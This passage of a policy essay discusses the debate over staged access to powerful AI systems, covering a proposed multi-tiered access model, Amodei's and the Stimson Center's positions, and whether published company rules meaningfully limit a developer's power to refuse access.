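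Supporters of staged access reply that some capabilities are too dangerous to give to everyone. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) would grant access to the most capable systems based on legitimate need, the organization's responsibility, technical safeguards and the consequences of misuse. Identity checks and logs would link every use to someone accountable. The paper also proposes an upper limit beyond which nobody should build or deploy a system, which would restrict developers as well as customers. Amodei agrees that open models can widen access and competition, but denies that they necessarily help defenders more than attackers.

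Much of this disagreement is about the time that restrictions give defenders. If dangerous capabilities spread within a year, defenders have less than a year, and the benefit depends on how many flaws they repair before then. The Stimson Center fears that restrictions will draw money and attention away from repairs, while Anthropic sees early access as a way to start them.

Showing that a company runs its program for safety reasons wouldn't answer the critics, because the company would still have the power to refuse access. Published rules limit that power whatever the company's motives, but only weakly while the company can rewrite them and no outside body can enforce them.
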